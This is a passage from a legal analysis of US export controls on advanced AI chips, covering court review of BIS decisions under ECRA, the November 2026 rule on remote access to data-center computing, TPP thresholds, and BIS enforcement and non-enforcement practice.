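Courts don't read a statute as barring constitutional claims unless its wording is very clear. In Webster v. Doe (1988), the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring such claims even though the APA did not allow a court to review the dismissal itself. ECRA has no wording that clearly bars constitutional claims.

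Winning such a challenge is difficult. FedEx argued that the rules deprived it of liberty and property by making it responsible for packages it could not realistically inspect. It said its only safe course was to return every shipment addressed to a listed party, including lawful ones. It also argued that it was irrational to punish carriers without proof of knowledge while requiring that proof for customers.

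For economic rules like these, courts ask only whether the rule is rationally related to a legitimate aim, and Bates found that this one was. He reasoned that large carriers deal with the rules constantly and can learn them, whereas a customer may ship something only once. He added that a rule may cover somewhat more conduct than it needs to. FedEx did not appeal this part of his ruling. A chipmaker arguing that a threshold is too low would face the same test and would almost certainly lose.

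Claims about unfair procedure are more likely to succeed. In Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the government should have shown a Chinese-owned American company the unclassified evidence and let it respond before ordering it to give up wind-farm projects in Oregon for security reasons. An American firm that lost an existing licence or other property because of a BIS order could make a similar argument. A foreign buyer with no property or presence in the United States usually could not, because the Supreme Court has held that foreign organizations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. Many companies on the Entity List are in that position.

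### Defending an enforcement case

A company can argue about the law more freely when prosecutors charge it with a crime, because it doesn't need a right to sue. The judge must decide what the regulation means before a jury can convict anyone of breaking it. The defendant can also argue that ECRA never authorized the regulation.

The law on weapons exports supports this by contrast. Under that law, the designation of items as defense articles "shall not be subject to judicial review", and courts have applied this bar against criminal defendants. ECRA removes the APA's review provisions but contains no general ban of this kind. The Supreme Court's ruling in McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson (2025), a private suit over advertising faxes, also supports this. The Court held that a trial judge could decide for himself whether the communications regulator had read the statute correctly. *The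 National Security Administrative State* (Donohue, 2026) explains that, under the ruling, a law sending direct challenges elsewhere does not stop judges from making that assessment in enforcement cases. The case did not involve ECRA, so it does not settle the matter for BIS.

The *Penalties* section of the U.S. Code requires the government to prove that a criminal defendant acted willfully. The maximum penalty is a $1 million fine and, for an individual, 20 years in prison. The defendant can also invoke the rule of lenity if the regulation remains unclear.

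Whether ECRA's ban on evasion covers a design-around could depend on lenity. ECRA forbids any action taken "with intent to evade" its provisions or the EAR. A broad reading of those words would make Nvidia's A800 illegal, because the company deliberately built it to fall below a limit. A narrow reading would cover only someone who tries to escape a duty that already applies, for example by hiding a listed buyer behind a shell company. The narrow reading is better because BIS publishes exact thresholds so that exporters know what they may sell, and a threshold would be little use to them if staying below it on purpose were a crime. Lenity would give a judge who was still unsure a further reason to choose it.

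Civil penalties are harder to fight. BIS usually does not have to prove that a company knew it was breaking the rules, and it can fine the company up to $300,000 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater. The company gets a formal hearing before an administrative law judge, but a senior Commerce Department official makes the final decision.

The export statute that ECRA largely replaced let a company appeal such a decision to the D.C. Circuit within 15 days, but ECRA's penalties section has no equivalent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Export Administration Regulations; Technical Amendments* also removed three references to the courts' power to review certain enforcement orders. If a company refused to pay a fine, the government might have to sue to collect it, and the company could try to raise its legal arguments then, though it is unclear how much of BIS's decision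 the court would reconsider. BIS can also revoke the company's licences or ban it from exporting, which may hurt the company far more than the fine.

A company might invoke lenity in a civil case too, because ECRA uses the same list of unlawful acts for crimes and civil penalties. In the Thompson/Center tax case, three justices applied lenity because the same definition could also lead to criminal charges. But the Supreme Court said in its 1995 ruling on harm to endangered species that lenity doesn't set the standard for challenging a whole regulation. Lenity is therefore more likely to help a company defend a particular sale than strike down a chip rule.

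A company could also argue that it had no fair notice. Millett rejected this argument from FedEx, partly because the company had already settled two cases over the same rule. Under the demanding test she described, a law is too vague only if it sets no standard of conduct at all. A company that BIS punished under a new reading of a rule would have a better case than FedEx, especially if BIS had earlier told exporters that the conduct was lawful.

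Many of these arguments never reach a judge because companies settle. In both of its settlements, FedEx gave up the right to seek judicial review. A company that depends on export licences has good reason to accept such terms, even if it thinks BIS misread the law.

### Will courts keep deferring on national security?

Shannon Moloney, who wrote her article as a law student, expects courts to uphold broad BIS decisions about who threatens national security. She counts nineteen uses of "national security" in ECRA, for purposes as different as stopping weapons proliferation and keeping the country's lead in science. A judge looking for the statute's best reading would probably find that it gives BIS wide discretion. Moloney still worries that BIS's brief explanations could lead judges to define the phrase more narrowly.

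Laura Donohue, a law professor at Georgetown University, finds that courts have become less willing to defer to the government on national security. Her main example is Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury (2024). The Treasury had sanctioned Tornado Cash, software that hides where cryptocurrency comes from. IEEPA let the Treasury block foreign "property", but an appeals court held that the word did not cover programs that nobody could own or control. Donohue also cites a 2025 Supreme Court order requiring that Venezuelan detainees receive notice and a chance to challenge their removal from the country.

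Donohue does not think Loper Bright transformed this area of law, because few national security cases had turned on Chevron. She also acknowledges that a trial court upheld a sanctions decision in March 2025 and treated the government's factual conclusions with respect.

Donohue's examples are weak evidence that an exporter could overturn a BIS rule. The users of Tornado Cash could sue under the APA and the detainees had personal liberty at stake, but an exporter has neither advantage. Moloney's prediction is more likely to be right for direct challenges, and ECRA's exemption gives it support beyond her analysis of the phrase "national security". The trend Donohue describes could matter more in criminal cases, where a judge already has to interpret the law and may give BIS's view less weight than before.

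Van Loon also shows what BIS might face without the exemption. The Treasury tried to apply an old statute to a technology its drafters had not imagined, as BIS does when it applies controls on goods to rented computing power. The Treasury lost once a court could look for the best reading of the statute.

### What the protection costs

The exemption lets BIS act before buyers can stockpile chips, and it spares the agency years of litigation over each new threshold. But a mistaken decision can last for years. A committee of officials from several departments can add a company to the Entity List by majority vote, but must vote unanimously to remove one. Its rules call for a vote on removal within 30 days. Moloney found that Hefei Bitland, which BIS listed in the same notice as Changji, waited four years. Three other companies each waited about three.

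Those delays do not prove that BIS was wrong to list the companies, and some may have changed their conduct before BIS removed them. But outsiders have little way to tell, because BIS rarely publishes its reasons. When it removed Hefei Bitland, it said only that it had relied on information it received and on the committee's review.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review*, anyone directly harmed by a BIS action can ask the Under Secretary to reconsider it. This appeal isn't available for some actions, including the making of regulations. A company that thinks a chip threshold is mistaken can write to BIS at any time, but no one outside the agency has to respond.

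Moloney recommends that BIS give listed companies specific facts, identify the part of ECRA it relies on and set a more realistic deadline for removals. She presents this partly as a way to protect BIS from the courts, but the legal risk is small under Katsas's ruling because judges will not check the facts behind a listing. The better reason is accuracy, because a company that knows why BIS listed it can point out a mistaken identity or an outdated business relationship.

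Without court rulings, exporters also have few independent interpretations of the regulations to rely on. Honest companies may give up lawful sales because they cannot risk being wrong, while smugglers who hide the buyer's name are not relying on a careful reading of the rules. Protection from court review is easiest to justify in the first weeks of a new control, when warning the market would let buyers stockpile, and harder to justify years later, when review would no longer create that risk.

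| Route | Who can use it | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Suit under the APA | Nobody, if BIS acted under ECRA; people whom the action harms, if it relied on another law such as IEEPA | Dismissal under ECRA; ordinary review under the other law |
| Ultra vires suit | A company or person that a BIS action harms, at least in the D.C. Circuit | BIS wins unless it broke a clear prohibition |
| Constitutional claim | Mainly people and companies with property or a presence in the United States | Attacks on export policy fail; complaints about unfair procedure have a better chance |
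| Defense in a criminal case | Anyone whom prosecutors charge | A judge decides what the rule means, and lenity may help the defendant |
| Defense against a civil penalty | A company or person that BIS accuses | A hearing inside the Commerce Department, often a settlement, and an uncertain path to court |
| Request to BIS | Listed companies and others whom a BIS action directly harms | Often slow, and the government keeps the final say |

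## Can rented computing power be brought under export control without a new law?

Before November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could usually rent one in a third country. BIS closed much of that gap without a new law, by controlling the sale of chips to data centers that rent them out to such companies. ECRA's wording supports this approach well when a data center bought its chips after the rule took effect. The support is weaker when the data center already owned the chips and later took on a Chinese customer, and weakest when it already had both the chips and the customer.

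### Computing as a service

In October 2008 a company asked BIS whether the EAR applied to cloud computing. BIS (2009) replied that a provider of computing capacity is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", so the service was not subject to the EAR. The provider would export something only if it also sent controlled software or unpublished technical instructions to the customer. It did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

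The opinion also described two limits on cloud providers. Americans could not provide any service, including computing, that they knew would directly assist missile programs in certain countries or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. Also, some computers had gone abroad under a licence exception that barred nationals of five countries, including Iran and North Korea, from using them, even remotely. BIS said this condition still bound a cloud provider that owned such a computer, unless the cloud spread work over so many machines that nobody could tell who was using which.

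In 2014 another company asked BIS about online services whose customers use software without downloading it. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) followed the earlier reasoning and found no export of software. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) credits this opinion with letting the online software industry grow quickly, because companies did not have to treat each customer's use as a possible export. The firm also points out that BIS wrote these opinions about particular facts and never intended them as a complete set of rules for the cloud.

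The opinions mattered more once BIS began restricting AI chips in 2022. Chinese companies could not receive the chips but, as Latham & Watkins explain, they could generally still use them over the internet if the chips were in the United States or another country that could receive them without a licence.

BIS narrowed the gap in November 2023. According to its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), sellers from then on needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries, including China, are on the embargo list. A Chinese company could therefore no longer buy chips for its own data center in Norway unless the seller had a licence, but it could still rent the same chips from a Norwegian owner. Renting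 was a design-around, and it was lawful under BIS's published view of the cloud.

### The guidance of May 2025

BIS (2025) presented its next step as "an update to previous advisory opinions". It had determined that companies in China and other embargoed countries could use advanced chips to train AI models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. According to A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule Rescinded*, a seller might therefore need a licence to supply a foreign cloud provider, but only if the seller knew, or had reason to know, that the provider would train models for a company headquartered in one of those countries and that the models would serve a weapons or military-intelligence purpose.

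A chipmaker seldom knows what its customer's customer will do with a finished model, so this test did not restrict most commercial rentals. A Chinese company could still rent computing power in Norway to train an ordinary chatbot. BIS could not have gone much further through guidance alone.

BIS went further when it granted individual licences, using its power over a chip's sale to limit who could use the chip remotely. In January 2026 it opened chips such as Nvidia's H200 to case-by-case sales to China. Sellers had to meet several conditions, which according to Baker McKenzie (2026) included customer checks and safeguards on remote access.

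### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. The bill would add "remote access" to the activities that ECRA lets the government control and license. Remote access, including negligent access, would mean a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction over a network from a different location, where the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy.

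The bill would not ban anything by itself, because BIS would first have to write regulations specifying which items and customers it covered. Latham & Watkins notes that the regulations could extend well beyond AI chips. The Senate's version is more specific and mentions the training of models that could help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction, carry out offensive cyber operations or conduct surveillance that undermines human rights.

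An earlier version passed the House in September 2024 and stalled in the Senate. In March 2026 the new bill was before the Senate Banking Committee. If it has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Senator Elizabeth Warren is expected to chair the committee in the next Congress, according to PYMNTS's *Warren Poised to Lead Senate Banking as FinTechs Weigh Launch Risks* (2026). The remote-access rule could also make the bill seem less urgent, much as Justice Alito suspected that ATF's rule on bump stocks had delayed a new gun law.

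### What the remote-access rule requires

BIS released the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS relied on ECRA to skip advance notice and comment. In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which advises the President on security.

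BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export certain advanced chips, reexport them from one foreign country to another or transfer them within a foreign country. The requirement applies if the person doing so knows the chips are for a data center that will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to a company headquartered in China or another listed place. BIS reviews applications case by case. The rule does not forbid anyone to rent out computing power. Export lawyers call it an end-use control because the need for a licence depends on what someone will do with the chips.

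The restriction applies to foreign data centers in any country, and whether the seller needs a licence depends on where the customer is headquartered. Johnson describes it too narrowly, as covering data centers in embargoed countries.

In the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, so a seller cannot safely ignore obvious signs. BIS also expects chip sellers, foreign factories and data centers to check who directly or indirectly owns their customers. The control covers indirect access, so it would still apply if a Chinese company rented through a reseller and the seller of the chips knew about the arrangement.

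Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main details:

- **Volume.** The control applies when customers headquartered in the listed places have access to more than 12,000,000 TPP, added up over all the chips. TPP is the measure of a chip's processing power that BIS adopted in 2023.
- **Linked data centers.** BIS adds together sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole.
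- **Later changes.** An owner that bought chips for other customers needs a licence before it starts providing this much computing power to a Chinese company. This applies even if the owner took no part in the original export.
- **Foreign-made equipment.** The EAR normally exempt a foreign product that contains only a small share of American parts. That exemption does not apply here, so a foreign-built server with covered chips inside it remains under control.

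A data center that was already providing this much computing power to such companies has until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule's effective date, to obtain a licence. If it continues to do so without one, it will "face future export restrictions".

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that an online shop or social network shows each user, because BIS reasons that they do not pose the same threat. The exemption could be hard to police because the same chips that run a recommender system can also train a language model. In the exchange that led to the 2009 opinion, the company told BIS that a cloud provider cannot see what application its customer is running. A provider that wants to use the exemption will now have to find out what the customer is running or trust the customer's description.

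The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller meets reporting requirements. The licence requirement depends on where the chip goes, so BIS does not have to prove what the seller knew about a data center's customers. It is also the most traditional kind of export control and the hardest to challenge in court.

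BIS adds that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with tighter chip controls or import restrictions. ECRA governs exports, so import restrictions would need another legal basis. After the tariff ruling, IEEPA could support a ban on certain imports but not a tariff.

### How many chips reach the threshold?

Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,800 gives roughly 760 chips, or 95 of the usual eight-chip servers.

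| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| A chip with a TPP of 21,000 | 21,000 | 572 |

The last row uses the ceiling BIS (2026) set in January for case-by-case sales to China of chips such as the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The number of chips falls as their speed rises, so the limit will tighten with each new generation unless BIS changes it.

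Training the most advanced models takes far more than 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their theoretical speed for 90 days, that many chips would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations. At that rate, they would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the limit in the earlier example of a split training run. They could still train a smaller model or adapt an existing one.

A Chinese company could get around the threshold by renting 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected data centers, which would give it 7,000 in all while keeping each site below the limit. Chips split up this way would be of limited use for a single large training run, because they have to exchange data constantly. If the company joined the sites with fast connections, BIS could argue that they had become linked data centers. But the company could easily run copies of a finished model at separate sites, with each site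 serving different users. The rule is therefore likely to restrict training models more than running them, although BIS says it wants to prevent both.

Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether BIS might count them together, and whether to separate the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. An operator that separated it to stay below the threshold would be designing around the rule. BIS could respond by rewriting its definition of linked data centers, which would be as legally simple as its 2023 revision of the chip thresholds.

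### Does ECRA's wording cover the rule?

ECRA gives BIS power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. It also requires BIS to keep a list of foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security or foreign policy, and to restrict the supply of controlled items to them. How well this wording supports the remote-access rule depends on when the data center gets its chips and when it takes on its Chinese customer.

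Suppose a Norwegian company buys 2,000 H100s in December 2026 and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer. Those 1,000 chips have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million, so the seller needs a licence. BIS has strong legal authority to require one because chips are plainly items, someone has to ship them to Norway, and Congress left BIS to decide which end uses are dangerous. Under Loper Bright, judges must respect that kind of delegation.

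The Norwegian company's best reply is that ECRA treats services separately. The Act lets the government control Americans' activities, including services, but only in connection with matters such as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence. Congress could have added commercial computing to that list. If it chose to limit the control of services, BIS should not be able to avoid the limit by attaching conditions to the goods a service provider needs.

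That argument has some force, since BIS openly wants to stop a service. But the power over Americans' activities applies even if no American product is involved, while an end-use control always limits what a buyer may do with a product. If BIS blocked the export of a machine tool to a workshop that makes missile parts to order, it would also be restricting the workshop's services, and few people would doubt its power to do so.

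Now suppose the company bought the chips for European customers and rents 1,000 of them to the Chinese developer a year later. The chips stay in place, but an in-country transfer under ECRA requires only a "change in the end-use or end user" of an item within the same foreign country. BIS can argue that the chips' end use has changed from serving European customers to training a Chinese company's model.

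The company could answer that it is still the end user and that the end use is still the sale of computing power. The 2009 opinion supports this answer, because BIS said in it that a cloud customer receives no commodity. In ordinary speech, a transfer also means that something changes hands, and the company could cite *Bond v. United States* (2014), in which the Supreme Court considered the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" when it interpreted a very broad statutory definition of that term.

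BIS should rely on the change of end use rather than a change of end user. The end use changes in Norway, where the chips are, but if the new end user is a company in Beijing, the change of end user has arguably not happened "within the same foreign country." BIS probably has the better reading when one Chinese company takes over a large block of chips for months. Its case is weaker if thousands of customers share the machines and the Chinese companies among them gradually use more of the computing power.

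In the third situation, the Norwegian company was already renting 1,000 chips to the Chinese developer when the rule took effect. If the rental continues, nobody exports anything, and the end use and end user stay the same. ECRA does not appear to let BIS punish the company for this alone.

The threatened penalty, however, is "future export restrictions". ECRA lets BIS refuse licences for the company's next chips and, if it finds a threat to national security or foreign policy, add the company to the Entity List. A data center needs new chips to stay competitive, so the threat may work even if BIS could not fine the company for continuing its existing service.

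| Situation | Wording in ECRA that BIS can use | Strength of BIS's case |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign data center buys chips to rent to a Chinese company | Export or reexport to a dangerous end use | Strong |
| It already owns the chips and later takes on the Chinese company | In-country transfer, defined as a change of end use | Fairly good |
| It was already renting to the Chinese company before the rule | Power to restrict future supplies | Weak for a fine, strong for refusing new chips |
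| The data center is in the United States | None, because the chips do not leave the country | The rule does not apply |

BIS cannot close the gap in the last row by revising this control. A Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia without triggering the control. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate that rental, because the bill covers foreign access to items inside the United States.

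A cloud provider could also raise the major questions doctrine, but in a direct lawsuit it would still have to show that ECRA clearly forbids the rule. A court would examine the weaker parts of the rule more closely if the government prosecuted an operator for a change of use.

### Do the old opinions count against BIS?

Unlike ATF in the bump-stock case, BIS can defend its rule without abandoning its earlier position, at least for new sales of chips. It can accept that computing is a service outside the EAR and still control the chips. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) similarly finds that the rule "materially narrows the scope of the carve-out" for cloud services without entirely overturning BIS's position.

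Part of the 2009 opinion supports BIS. The agency said that limits on remote use could stay attached to a computer after export and bind a cloud provider, an idea close to the one behind the new rule. It made an exception for clouds in which nobody can tell who is using which machine, but explained that the limits would be impractical there, not that it lacked the power to impose them. A provider could cite that exception, though an operator that sets aside 1,000 chips for one customer knows which machines the customer is using.

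A provider could argue that Congress accepted BIS's view of the cloud when it used the words "export" and "transfer" in ECRA, because BIS had held that view for nine years when Congress passed the law in 2018. The D.C. Circuit reasoned similarly in FedEx's case. The argument is weaker here because the cloud opinions were letters to individual companies, and BIS warned in the 2009 letter that different facts could lead to different duties. The Supreme Court rejected a stronger version of this argument in the tariff case.

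BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". That fairly describes its purpose, since renting chips gives a Chinese company much of what it would get by buying them. But the method is newer, because earlier controls depended mainly on who received the chips, while this one also depends on who the recipient's customers are.

A judge deciding how much respect to give BIS's position under Skidmore would therefore be weighing a recent position, and might also doubt how much it reflects BIS's own expertise, because BIS has said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this rule. This would matter little where ECRA's text is clear, but it could make BIS's reading of "in-country transfer" less persuasive in a close case.

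### Does the House bill show that BIS lacked the power?

Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version with Senator Ron Wyden, said that under current law BIS "has no authority to require a license" when bad actors use American chips remotely. Any company that challenges the rule will quote him. But Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the bill "makes it clear" that export control law covers cloud computing, which suggests that it would confirm an existing power rather than create a new one.

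In November 2026 Moolenaar welcomed the rule, saying it closed loopholes China had been "exploiting for years" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). His support helps BIS politically but has almost no legal value, because neither his statements nor McCormick's can show what Congress meant in 2018. In Changji's case, the D.C. Circuit also gave little weight to a pending bill.

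Unlike the rule, the bill would let BIS regulate access itself, whether or not anyone exports a chip or changes its use. It would cover data centers in the United States and rentals already under way, the two situations where BIS's authority under ECRA is weakest. BIS would also no longer need the in-country transfer argument. The bill is therefore reasonable evidence that BIS lacks a general power over remote access, but poor evidence that it cannot control chip sales to foreign cloud providers.

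### Were earlier rentals already illegal?

Morrison Foerster reports that the rule also makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access before November 2026. These assertions matter because an agency needs express permission from Congress to make a retroactive rule, as the Supreme Court held in *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988). But if the law already required a licence for an earlier deployment, the government could seek penalties for it without applying the new rule retroactively.

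BIS could argue that the control it introduced in November 2023 can cover rented computing power. In guidance from May 2026, BIS said that sellers need a licence when advanced chips are "for" companies headquartered in China or the other listed places. If a Norwegian company bought 1,000 chips under a contract to reserve them all for one Chinese developer, the chips would in a sense be "for" that developer. But the same guidance first describes the requirement as applying to exports "to" such companies, which suggests that the Chinese company has to receive the chips.

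The narrower reading fits the rest of the record better. BIS had told cloud providers since 2009 that their service was not subject to the EAR. Its May 2025 guidance required a link to weapons or military intelligence, which would have been largely unnecessary if every rental of the chips to a Chinese company already needed a licence. Wiley likewise concludes that export controls did not bar these rentals before the new rule.

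The rule's wording also helps the operators. BIS repeatedly calls the restrictions "new" and says it is imposing them "through this rule". It also gives existing providers 90 days to get a license if they wish to continue, which would make little sense if the service had already been illegal for three years. A company facing a penalty for an ordinary rental in 2024 would also have a good fair-notice defense, because BIS had published the opposite view.

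Some earlier deployments were illegal under any reading of the law. A seller broke the rules if it knowingly supplied chips without a licence to a data center that a Chinese parent company owned through a subsidiary. A seller also broke them if it knew the chips would train a model for Chinese military intelligence. In these cases, the government would have to prove what the seller knew and who owned the buyer, instead of defending a new reading of the law.

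Operators that hold chips from an unlicensed sale are in a less certain position. The May 2026 guidance said that, "until further notice from BIS", it did not require "bona fide operators" of data centers to stop using their chips. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) reads this as covering data centers that may have received chips without a valid licence. Holland & Knight (2026) note that BIS did not define a bona fide operator. The guidance also did not promise to forgive the original sale, and BIS could treat the new rule as that further notice.

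BIS is accepting public comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expect the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be key issues for the industry. After comments close, BIS will have about four weeks to change the rule before the 90-day deadline on 17 February, when existing providers will need a licence.

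## What can enforcement discretion do against evasion?

An agency that doubts it can reinterpret a law can still decide whom to pursue, for what and how hard. US courts rarely interfere when an agency decides not to act. BIS has used this freedom, along with its wide discretion over licences, to tighten chip controls and to loosen them, and it did both in a single press release on 13 May 2025.

### Why courts rarely review a decision not to act

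Prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to stop states from using drugs that it had never approved for that purpose. The FDA refused. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review such a refusal. An agency that declines to act has weighed its staffing, priorities and chances of winning, and a court is poorly placed to reassess them. The agency also hasn't used its power against anyone, so people have less need of a court's protection.

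The Court left room for exceptions. A statute may tell the agency when it must act. A court might also step in if an agency refuses to act only because it wrongly thinks it lacks the power to, or if it adopts a policy so extreme that it abandons its duties.

*United States v. Texas* (2023) made it harder to sue an agency for not enforcing the law. Texas and Louisiana argued that the Department of Homeland Security had to arrest more immigrants than its priorities called for, because the statutes said officials "shall" arrest them. Eight justices ruled against the states, five of them on the ground that nobody normally has a right to sue over the government's failure to prosecute someone else. A chipmaker that lost sales to a smuggler would face the same obstacle if it sued BIS for not acting. It would also lack a claim under the APA, because ECRA exempts BIS from the provisions that allow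 one.

### A letter about one chip

BIS can tighten a control for a single company by sending an is-informed letter. The EAR require a licence when a seller knows a chip is for certain uses, such as a supercomputer in China. They also let BIS notify a seller that particular sales carry an unacceptable risk of such a use, and the seller then needs a licence regardless of what it knew before. Officials may give the notice orally if they confirm it in writing within two working days.

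On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia had designed the chip to fall just below the 2023 thresholds. The government cited the risk that buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. The published thresholds did not measure either property. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. AMD reported a similar requirement for its MI308 chip.

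To issue the letter, BIS only had to judge the risk unacceptable. It did not have to prove IFP's claim that Chinese orders for the H20 already broke the supercomputer ban.

BIS does not publish these letters. The public learned of this one because Nvidia had to tell its investors, and a privately owned company might never disclose one. A competitor that received no letter could keep designing chips to limits that BIS no longer trusted. The response was also slow. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit in a way that enabled AI work, "I'm going to control it the very next day", but BIS sent the letter sixteen months after that warning.

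### The guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips

Most chip controls limit what China can buy, but in May 2025 BIS issued guidance about chips that China designs. Huawei's Ascend processors are among the main Chinese alternatives to Nvidia's. BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably obtained them through a breach of US controls, because factories cannot make such chips without American technology and would have needed a licence to make them. General Prohibition 10 of the EAR forbids anyone to buy, sell, use or service an item knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it. BIS named three Ascend models and warned that people who used them without authorization risked penalties.

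The press release originally described the guidance as saying that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. BIS soon replaced that wording with a warning about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including Ascend models. China's commerce ministry still objected and threatened legal action against anyone who helped carry out the policy.

The revised wording was closer to the law. Under General Prohibition 10, an offence depends on how someone made or obtained the particular chip and on what the user knew, and BIS cannot remove those conditions in a press release. But the guidance makes it harder for a user to claim ignorance. BIS also said it did not intend to pursue anyone who obtained a chip only to test what it could do. This is enforcement discretion, since the ban stays in place and the agency announces which breaches it will overlook.

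### The ban on evasion and recent prosecutions

The EAR repeat ECRA's ban on acting "with intent to evade" export controls. That ban is better read as not covering design-arounds, and BIS's conduct supports this reading. BIS responded to Nvidia's A800 and H800 with new thresholds and to the H20 with a letter, and it did not charge Nvidia with evasion over any of these chips. If BIS now punished a design-around as evasion, the designer could cite this history to argue that it had no fair notice.

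The ban on evasion is most useful against a chain of transactions in which each step looks lawful on its own. BIS must prove intent in an evasion case, whereas it can usually impose a civil penalty for an unlicensed export without proving even knowledge. It therefore has little reason to charge evasion when it can clearly show an unlicensed export.

Criminal cases have concentrated on smuggling. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors said people in the wider network put a fake company's labels on chips and misdescribed them in shipping papers. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, over an alleged diversion scheme involving $2.5 billion of servers sold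 to a Southeast Asian company.

By November 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) had counted seventeen defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department, it also claimed an "eighteen-fold increase" in export penalties over the Biden administration. The departments gave no totals, and the claim is hard to accept if it refers to the full amount of the penalties. BIS fined the hard-drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023, and eighteen times that penalty alone would be $5.4 billion.

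### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences worldwide for advanced chips and for the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced AI models. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025. Two days before that date, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it had told its officials not to enforce the rule and planned to repeal it.

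Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement fell under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect, and it allows Congress to cancel them through a fast-track vote. GAO answered a year after the announcement, in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026).

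Commerce argued that it had only started the repeal process and told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO agreed that the planned repeal was not yet final, but found that the decision not to enforce was final and was a "rule" that Commerce should have sent to Congress.

To explain why, GAO compared Commerce's announcement with earlier cases. For a year, the Education Department had not penalized student borrowers who missed payments, but the payments remained due and interest kept accruing, so the borrowers' legal duties had not changed. GAO treated that as a question of when to enforce. Commerce, by contrast, was acting as if the AI Diffusion Rule no longer existed. Its lawyers had predicted a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which GAO cited as evidence that the announcement changed more than the agency's internal procedures.

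That reasoning is persuasive, because exporters who read the announcement had no practical reason to apply for the new licences. But GAO cannot make an agency submit a rule, and the Act largely keeps courts out of such disputes. Congress would also have needed the President's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each house, to cancel the policy.

Commerce could have avoided the dispute by suspending or repealing the AI Diffusion Rule. ECRA lets BIS skip advance notice and comment, so it could have done this within days by publishing a short rule. Instead, the AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another eighteen months. BIS formally repealed most of it in November 2026, in the same document as its rule on remote access to chips, and wrote that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced".

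In the meantime, exporters could not tell which parts of the rule still mattered. According to Morrison Foerster, some provisions had codified earlier BIS guidance. The final repeal kept two parts, a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of US controls on foreign-made chips. A company that ignored the whole rule because of the press release therefore took a risk. The government generally has five years to seek a penalty, and a new administration could decide to penalize exports made during the period of non-enforcement. The company would have a strong defense based on the government's public assurance, but it would have been safer if BIS had changed the regulation.

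### The Affiliates Rule and the H200

BIS changed its regulations to suspend the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List to companies owned by listed parties. According to the suspension notice in the Federal Register, the rule adds up the shares of all listed owners, so it covers a company if two listed parties own 25% each. In the same notice, BIS scheduled the rule to return automatically on 10 November 2026.

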